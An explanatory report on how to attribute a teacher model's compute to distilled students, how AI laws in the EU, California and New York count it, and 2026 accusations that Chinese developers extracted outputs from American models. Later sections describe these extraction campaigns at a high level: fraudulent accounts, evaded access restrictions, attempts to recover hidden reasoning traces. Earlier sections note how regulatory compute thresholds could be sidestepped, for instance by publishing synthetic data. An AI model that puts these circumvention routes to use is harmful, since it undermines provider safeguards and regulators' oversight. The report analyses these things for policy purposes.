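One option is to count none of the teacher's compute toward the student. This avoids double counting when adding up compute across many models, because each teacher's training is already counted under the teacher's own name. But a student's recorded compute then doesn't explain how capable it is. Training on R1's text added less than 0.1% to the Qwen student's own compute, yet made it far better at competition mathematics than Alibaba's ordinary version of the same base model.

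Erben and colleagues recommend counting **only the teacher's forward passes** when the teacher is frozen. This rule has the advantage of counting work done for the particular student, but the amount of that work depends much more on the teaching method than on how much the student gains. In R1's case, it is too small to show in the table. Maverick's total depends on which passes the rule includes. If only the extra passes count, and Meta added little new data, the total hardly changes. If every pass that gave Maverick a target counts, the total rises nearly sevenfold, although most of those passes would have happened without Maverick.

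One rule would count all of the teacher's training compute toward each student. DeepSeek distilled six models from R1, so this rule would count 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP across them for a training run that took 4 × 10²⁴. It would also assign more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters. That exceeds the compute used to train the 32-billion-parameter student itself, which scored nearly twice as high on GPQA. Such a large figure is a poor guide to what the small model can do. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the compute. Under this rule it took 103% of BERT's compute, so distillation appears to have saved nothing, even though BERT already existed.

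**A share for each student.** Dividing the teacher's compute among its students avoids the double counting, but someone has to choose the shares. The table splits Behemoth's compute equally between Maverick and Scout because Epoch AI describes both as its students, although Meta gives details only for Maverick. Splitting it in proportion to the number of tokens each student was trained on would lower Maverick's total to about 2.1 × 10²⁵, before counting any extra passes. R1's weights are public, so anyone can train another student on its text, and each new student would reduce the compute attributed to models finished long before.

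The last two rules also need a stopping point, because teacher models have teachers of their own. DeepSeek made R1's first reasoning examples from the traces of R1-Zero. Meta used earlier Llama models as judges to remove more than half of Maverick's fine-tuning data, so those judges influenced what Maverick learned. Moonshot, a Chinese company, post-trained its model Kimi K2 in environments whose tools, tasks and grading criteria came from other models.

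Counting the compute used to train a teacher's own teacher doesn't always change the total much. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 GPU hours, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation, which would add less than 4% to R1's total. The increase is small because the two models share a base model that the total already includes. It would be larger if the teacher's own teacher were a separate and much larger model.

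A teacher's compute should be counted only once when adding up the compute of a whole industry, but it should be counted again for each student when estimating the compute behind that student, so no single total works for both. A database could support both uses by listing the student's own compute separately from the teacher's name, training compute and forward passes. For many closed models, though, outsiders don't know whether there was a teacher.

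### Estimating closed models from their scores

When a developer doesn't disclose enough to count operations or chips, Epoch AI may infer training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses each curve to estimate compute from the closed model's score, and takes the median of the estimates.

To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a true figure of 1.0 × 10²⁴. The estimate for Qwen2.5-72B was nearly double the true figure, and the one for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low.

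Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores should be too high for distilled models, because a distilled model's scores reflect its teacher's training as well as its own. Maverick shows how large the error might be. *The Llama 4 Herd* reproduces Meta's results, in which the pre-trained Maverick scored 85.5% on MMLU and 61.2% on MATH, compared with 85.2% and 53.5% for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An estimate for Maverick based only on these scores, with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference, would have been at least as high, or at least 17 times Maverick's own training compute.

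That guess happens to be closer to the compute behind Maverick, including Behemoth's, than to Maverick's own, but it isn't a measurement of either. Besides having a teacher, Maverick differed from the older model in its mixture-of-experts design, newer data and newer training methods, and Meta hasn't published a version trained without Behemoth. A teacher and a more efficient design both raise scores for a given amount of compute, so the scores can't show which was responsible.

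Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when answering. It also didn't use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because algorithms had improved since the comparison models came out, which would have made the estimate too high. Distillation also makes the estimate too high, but it is harder to allow for because the public can see when a model was released and whether it reasons at length, but not whether it was distilled.

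Epoch AI's notes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet contain a rare exception. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the model "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". If so, the estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't have this particular error.

Distillation could more easily undermine the compute estimate for GPT-4.1. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by then. The first reason holds only if outperforming GPT-4.5 takes comparable compute, which would not be true if GPT-4.1 had been distilled from a larger model. The second shows only how much compute OpenAI could have used. Epoch AI doesn't say that GPT-4.1 was distilled, and its conclusion may well be right, but the scores are weaker evidence for it than they would be if GPT-4.1 were known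 to have had no teacher.

Unknown teachers can also distort the curves. If some of the comparison models are distilled, the curve will show high scores at low compute, and the method will underestimate the compute of a closed model that had no teacher. Epoch AI advises against using score-based compute estimates to study how scores depend on compute. Such estimates are also unsuitable for measuring the savings from distillation, because they assume that a model needed the usual amount of compute for its scores.

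### Estimating them from size or price

Another approach estimates the number of active parameters from a model's generation speed or price, since both depend on it. The 6ND rule then gives the training compute from that number and an estimate of the number of training tokens. If both estimates are good, the result is roughly right for the student's own training, but it leaves out the teacher's compute.

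Epoch AI places o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini below 10²⁵ FLOP because they are small. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, it estimates 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o mini and 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't said how it trained GPT-4o mini. If it distilled the model from GPT-4o, the total compute, including all of the teacher's training, would be between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the entire range for GPT-4o mini alone.

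A model's size can be a misleading guide even to its own training compute. Scout and Maverick have the same number of active parameters, and Scout has about a quarter as many in total, yet Scout took 5.0 million GPU hours to train and Maverick 2.38 million, because Scout was trained on more text. Developers often train small models for longer, and outsiders can't tell how long from a model's speed or price. Price also includes a profit margin that outsiders have to guess.

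### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a better model than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, but it probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had usually trained each generation with roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing this trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training.

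Two methods give very different estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that seems to come from benchmark scores. For its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead used evidence about the chips, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, those ranges imply 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the one on the list. Estimates from benchmark scores are too low for a large model with disappointing scores, whereas for a distilled model they are expected to be too high.

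Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's lower compute to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training much more valuable, so a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI stresses that the factor of ten is rough and depends on the benchmark. Doing the same post-training on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage with rivals catching up, so it used a smaller model.

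None of this shows that OpenAI distilled GPT-5 from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI mentions distillation only as something OpenAI could have used to make a model faster and cheaper to run. It also raises, but does not answer, the general question of whether a model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its synthetic data.

Whether GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 could depend on how much of GPT-4.5's compute is counted toward GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 wrote training text for GPT-5 and all of GPT-4.5's training compute is counted, GPT-5's total is higher than GPT-4.5's, however little its own training took. If only the compute used to write the text is counted, GPT-5's total is probably still lower. The claim that GPT-5 used less compute is probably true of the final training runs, but it is poor evidence that a company without a model like GPT-4.5 could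 have made GPT-5 with the same compute. It doesn't rule that out either, since reasoning methods alone might explain the whole difference.

### The models of 2026

Public compute estimates for the closed models of 2026 are scarce and speculative. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a large 2026 model, which its author thinks is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 too. This is one forum writer's guess, and it would be a poor guide to the compute used to train any smaller models that either company may have trained on the outputs of its largest.

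A newer problem arises when developers of open models merge several specialist models into one student, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V4. The final model keeps none of the specialists' parameters, so a strict reading of Epoch AI's rule would treat them as teachers and exclude their training compute. A looser reading would include it as part of the student's post-training. Ten specialists that each used 3% as much compute as pre-training would add compute equal to 30% of pre-training. In its joint essay, Epoch AI said that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, so specialists could add much more than this if that growth continued.

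Estimates for whole companies avoid some of these choices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers have and how they divide it between research, training and running their models. If one company trains both the teacher and the student, its total counts each once, so nobody has to decide how much of the teacher's compute to attribute to the student. But the total doesn't show how much compute went into any one model, and when a company distils from a rival's model, the teacher's compute is in the rival's total.

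## How AI laws count the teacher's compute

The EU's AI Act and the state laws of California and New York use training compute to decide which models carry extra legal duties. A distilled model's duties can therefore depend on how much of its teacher's compute the law counts. The EU counts the compute used to generate private training text with a teacher, but not the compute used to train the teacher. California's law has no rule for teacher models. In 2025 New York's legislature tried a separate clause for models distilled from the largest ones.

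### Why laws use compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

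The Act's *Recital 111* calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), officials described compute as an imperfect proxy but thought benchmarks were still too immature to classify models reliably. Erben and colleagues add that compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold places the duties mainly on the developers with the most money.

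Distillation weakens both arguments, because part of a student's ability comes from compute that someone else may have paid for. Llama 4 Maverick roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B on a broad exam, though its own training used about a fifth of the EU compute threshold and Llama 3.1 405B's used nearly four times the threshold.

How much it matters that a compute threshold misses a student model depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues distinguish between examining the first models to reach a new level of capability and examining every model at that level. They favour the first aim and would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Missing a student would then do less harm, because the regulator would already have examined its teacher. But a student can have a dangerous ability without its teacher's safeguards, and a regulator concerned with the ability itself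 would want to examine both models.

### What the EU counts

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to count compute. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the annex lists specific cases.

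| Use of compute | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes |
| Training any weights that the model started from or that the developer merged into it | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher ("parent model") used in distillation | No |
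| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations, and experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

A hypothetical student model with 50 billion active parameters takes 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 30 trillion tokens. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters generates 2 trillion tokens for it, and the developer keeps the best quarter. Generating all the text takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Counting only the kept text would give 9.4 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The Commission counts the discarded text too because the developer had to generate all of it to find the best samples.

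Publishing the text would lower the total to 9.0 × 10²⁴ without changing the student. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public text. The exemption makes sense for pages collected from the web, but it also gives a developer near the threshold a reason to publish a dataset it commissioned. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of compute will encourage designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

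The annex has no specific rule for a teacher that scores text instead of writing it, but under the general rule the scoring should count because it contributes to the student's capabilities. If the 400-billion-parameter teacher scored all 30 trillion tokens, the scoring alone would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the threshold.

Co-distillation is harder to classify because the teacher's forward passes are also used to train the teacher. Maverick is above the threshold if all the teacher passes that produced its training targets count, but below it if only the extra passes that Meta ran for Maverick count.

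The Act also has a lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models have basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. For this threshold, the annex counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so it excludes the compute a teacher uses to generate training text. Few recent students would need that compute to reach the threshold. One of the annex's examples, a model with only 600 million parameters, reached 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because it trained on 36 trillion tokens.

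### Does the teacher's training ever count?

According to the law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines require developers of distilled or quantised models to include the FLOP used to create the original model. This is right for quantised models, because they reuse the original's weights, stored with less precision. But for distilled models it contradicts the annex, under which developers need not include "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation".

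The teacher's training compute can still count under two other rules. If a developer makes a student by removing parts of the teacher and training what remains, the student starts from the teacher's weights, so the compute used to produce those weights counts.

The other rule defines what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries between models hard to draw. If the Commission regarded a student as a later form of its owner's teacher, the student would share the teacher's classification regardless of its own compute. That seems unlikely for a student with its own large pre-training run, like Maverick, but more plausible for one that the developer made by cutting down the teacher.

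Excluding teachers also makes the compute total depend on how a developer merges specialist models. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes ten copies, and trains each copy with reinforcement learning using 3% of that amount. If it averages the ten sets of weights, all the reinforcement learning counts, and the total is 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it merges them by on-policy distillation, the specialists are parent models, and on a plain reading their 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning doesn't count. The final model might be equally capable either way.

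Under a third rule, developers that modify another company's model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on R1's text used less than a thousandth of Qwen's training compute. DLA Piper points out that fine-tuning can materially change a model's capabilities with far less compute than the one-third threshold, and the models distilled from R1 are a clear example.

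### When a student stays below the threshold

A student model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can still face the stricter duties. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that they apply, and the Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and if it thinks the model isn't advanced enough to pose systemic risks, it must provide the evidence. Below the threshold, a developer doesn't currently have to notify the Commission just because its model is highly capable, so the Commission has to find highly capable student models itself.

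The standard for designation also changes over time, because the European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time. A student that matches last year's best models may not qualify, even though those models came under the stricter rules when they were new.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, based on the news service MLex's account of an internal note. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July, doesn't appear to have changed the threshold. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the package, covers new deadlines and exemptions but no change to the compute thresholds.

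Mayer Brown also dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 2026, but the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists the date as 18 July 2025 and had no amended version in May 2026.

### A narrower count, and an objection from industry

Erben and colleagues, who were among the outside experts advising the Commission on the guidelines, also hold that compute should count unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. They leave out the teacher's training, as the annex does, and count a frozen teacher's forward passes during the student's training. But they would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that can be reused, even if the data is private.

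In their view, nobody can trace how much a teacher's training contributes to its student, and text that many models can learn from raises a related problem, because the compute used to generate it doesn't belong to any one of them. The Commission's annex has no rule for dividing that compute. If a developer trains three models on the same private dataset, each model's total apparently has to include all the compute used to generate the dataset.

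Under the narrower count, the total depends even more on the method of distillation. In the invented example, 2 trillion tokens of reusable text would add nothing, while using a teacher to score all the student's text would add 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues also recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the current one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Raising it would put more distilled models below the threshold. They acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and distillation has a similar effect. They favour raising it partly because regulators have the staff to examine only a limited number of models. They accept that a threshold will miss some models, because the Commission can still designate those individually.

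Industry makes a more practical objection, that developers can't trace the compute used for synthetic data to the final training mix. A developer may generate text over many months, filter it, have another model rewrite it and use parts of it in several models. By the final training run, it may have no record of how much compute went into each part.

The Commission's rule avoids some of this difficulty. Because discarded samples count, a developer can add up everything it generated for a model without tracing which tokens it kept. But it still has to decide which model each batch was for, and to separate discarded samples from failed experiments in generating data, which don't count. For example, a developer that generates a dataset, finds that it doesn't help and throws it all away can leave it out, but if it keeps 1% of the dataset, it has to count all of it.

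The objection is strongest for a shared pool of text that a company has built up over years. It is weaker for a dataset commissioned for one student, because the developer could estimate how much the teacher wrote from ordinary records of chip use or API bills. For students like R1's, writing the training text took too little compute to affect their legal status. Tracing matters mainly for models that are close to the threshold or that, like phi-4, learned largely from synthetic text.

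### The American rules

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It had no rule for distillation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept its threshold.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer that builds on someone else's base model must therefore count that model's training compute, but not a teacher's, because training a student on a teacher's outputs doesn't modify the teacher. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the compute used to write synthetic data counts. Because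 the threshold is ten times the EU's, this would matter only for very large students. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes many of the smaller companies that might use distillation to catch up.

New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, dealt with distillation directly. A model could qualify as a frontier model in either of two ways:

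- Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute.
- The developer made it by knowledge distillation from a model of that kind, using over $5 million of compute.

Under the second route, the law covers a student if its teacher is large enough and the student's own cost exceeds a low limit, so no one has to decide what share of the teacher's compute to count.

However, the bill defines knowledge distillation narrowly, as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Training a student that matches its teacher in mathematics but not in general knowledge might not qualify. On-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own text, might not count as supervised learning. Merging specialists of the student's own size falls outside the definition because it involves no larger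 model.

New York amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so the clause described here may not be in the final version. If the amended act uses California's definition alone, a student's status in New York depends on its own training compute, regardless of its teacher's size.

### Two students under each rule

The table applies these rules to two versions of the hypothetical student, one that learned from a teacher its developer owns and one that learned from text its developer bought through another company's API. In both cases the teacher trained on 50 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the student had a large pre-training run of its own. If an H100 costs $2 per hour and runs at 40% utilisation, training would cost about $12.5 million for the student and about $167 million for the teacher.

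| Rule | Student of its owner's teacher | Student of purchased outputs |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, private text | 1.06 × 10²⁵: above the 10²⁵ threshold | The same, if the buyer can work it out |
| EU guidelines, published text | 9.0 × 10²⁴: below | The same |
| Erben and colleagues, reusable text | 9.0 × 10²⁴: below 10²⁵ and their proposed 10²⁶ | The same |
| Revoked executive order | 9.0 × 10²⁴: below 10²⁶ | The same |
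| California's SB 53 | 9.0 × 10²⁴: below 10²⁶ | The same |
| New York's bill of June 2025 | A frontier model, if its abilities are similar to the teacher's; the developer has duties | Also a frontier model on that condition; the developer has duties only if it has spent over $100 million training frontier models |

The figures for SB 53 and the executive order leave out the teacher's writing, but including it would not bring the student near 10²⁶.

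Only the New York bill treats the two developers differently, because of their spending. The owner's spending passed $100 million when it trained the teacher. The buyer spent far less and would have no duties under the bill unless it had trained other frontier models. The clause would therefore have applied mainly to large companies' own smaller models and might not have covered a new competitor that bought its training text.

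### Who could know the figure?

The EU's rule for synthetic data makes no exception for text bought from another company. The buyer knows how many tokens it paid for, but to convert them to FLOP it also needs the teacher's active parameter count, which companies with closed models rarely disclose. The seller knows that count and how much text it sold, but may not know whether the customer trained a model on the text, or which model.

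The buyer can only roughly estimate the teacher's size from its price and speed. Suppose it can narrow the size only to between 100 billion and 1 trillion active parameters. Generating the 2 trillion tokens then took between 4 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the student's total between 9.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would qualify because it is within 30% of every total in that range, but the buyer still wouldn't know whether its model had crossed the threshold. The buyer is also supposed to make this estimate before the large pre-training run starts, when it may not have bought the text yet.

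None of this is a problem if the teacher's weights are public, because anyone can look up its size.

For closed teachers, the Commission is better placed than either company to calculate the figure. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* reports that the summary must name any models that generated synthetic training data. The Commission's AI Office can also request technical documentation from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including details of a model's architecture and computing resources. It could combine the buyer's token count with the seller's parameter count without either company seeing the other's figures. But the buyer would have to admit that it used the teacher, which it may not want to do if the seller's terms forbid training on the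 outputs.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, a check that doesn't rely on disclosure. It could flag a distilled student even if the developer had reported every FLOP correctly. This wouldn't prove that the model had a teacher, but it would help regulators find models whose compute is a poor guide to their abilities.

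## What is known of developers training on rivals' models

In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused at least seven Chinese developers of training on the outputs of closed American models. Distillation itself is legal and common, and the accusations are mainly about doing it without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

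A developer that distils a rival's model without permission has little reason to say so, so most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell access to the teacher models. These companies can count requests but can't see what customers do with the answers.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The company said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a June letter to two senators. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), brought the number of accused labs to seven.

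The table combines the February figures with the June count in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, and the September counts for five labs in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. All these figures are lower limits.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
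| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not stated | February |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not stated | February |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not stated | February |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | September |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
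| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

The two Alibaba counts overlap by about five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Alibaba's daily average rose from about 640,000 exchanges in the June disclosure to 1.6 million in the September one, and DeepSeek's July average of 860,000 a day was over five times its entire February count. The developers may have sent far more requests, but Anthropic may also have become better at recognising them.

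Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

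These details make the accusations more credible than the totals alone would, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying records. SCSP calls the counts allegations that nobody has independently verified.

Most of the requests in the February disclosure involved coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which would make Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that developers gain much from this, but if Anthropic is right, DeepSeek thought it was worth trying.

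### OpenAI's account

OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee in February that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to collect model outputs, according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, gives more detail about a separate campaign, whose operators tried to extract the hidden reasoning traces of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the operators hadn't broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations.

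The activity began in early July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it says it stopped the campaign, it had found 15,000 users. It linked a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but couldn't tell whether all the activity was connected. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI also didn't disclose how many of the users belonged to that cluster or how often the attempts succeeded.

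The figure of 15,000 users therefore doesn't measure Moonshot's activity. The amount of text may also have been small. If every prompt on the two busiest days had produced 10,000 tokens, the total would have been 160 million tokens, about 4% of the text that DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1.

Hidden traces may be worth more per token than ordinary answers. Independent researchers showed that same summer that outsiders could recover them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. After the researchers reported the weakness, their methods stopped working. Their tests support OpenAI's claim that extraction was possible, but they don't help identify who attempted it in July.

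### The American government's case

In an April White House memo, science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He wrote that they had used tens of thousands of accounts, ASIS International reported. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property.

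The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed official accusation on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

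The agencies listed the American models that each developer had used and the skills it wanted. Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to the summary in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

The agencies named GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek can't have used it for the original R1, though it might have used it for a later version. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. A developer can run that model on its own chips, so using it as a teacher needn't involve any deception.

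The agencies also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert had argued in August that Kimi K3 came out too soon for Fable 5 to have influenced it much. Both could be true if Moonshot added the data late in training. The agencies gave no amount that would settle this.

The advisory may not be independent of the companies' accusations. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation. If the agencies relied on the companies' records, their findings give the accusations official backing but add less new evidence than a separate investigation would.

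### What Chinese researchers have published

Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for evidence of distillation. Their findings, published in November, appear in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate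 several AI agents.

These papers are stronger evidence than a provider's request counts because the people who trained the student models describe both the teacher's outputs and how they used them. However, the projects are much smaller than the alleged campaigns. 10,000 tokens for each of 10,750 examples would come to about 108 million tokens. The papers show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have trained models on the outputs of American models, but not that Alibaba's best models depend on such outputs.

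Reuters also found that Chinese policy encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, though the government documents don't instruct companies to distil American models. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have recently asked the industry regulator what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

### Denials and counter-accusations

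Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had used his company's models as teachers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Two months later, OpenAI linked people working for Moonshot to the July campaign, but this link doesn't show what Moonshot trained on.

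China's Foreign Ministry called the White House's accusations groundless in April, and its Commerce Ministry later called American claims "groundless and legally unsound". At private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They told American officials that they were open to acting where distillation involved theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters.

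*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes a similar defence from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that distillation is widespread and that Chinese companies had advanced by using lawful data and better algorithms. Distillation is widespread, as Anthropic accepts, but that doesn't answer the accusation that the companies used fraudulent accounts.

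Chen and Zhang also point out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training Claude on their books without permission. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic is holding others to a standard it didn't meet itself, but not to whether Alibaba or Moonshot distilled Claude.

According to an OpenAI announcement cited in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used outputs from OpenAI, another American company, to train its models. An admission in court is better evidence than a provider's attribution of anonymous accounts to a developer, though it doesn't establish how much text xAI used or how much its models improved.

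American companies also disagree about how to respond to the accusations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged the government to let American firms use them.

### How much training text?

The amount of useful text in a campaign depends on three numbers:

usable tokens = exchanges × tokens the teacher writes per exchange × share kept for training

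Ten million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each would give a developer 100 billion tokens if it kept everything. That is about 23 times the 4.3 billion tokens used to train the models distilled from R1. But the exchanges may not average 10,000 tokens, and the developer may not keep them all.

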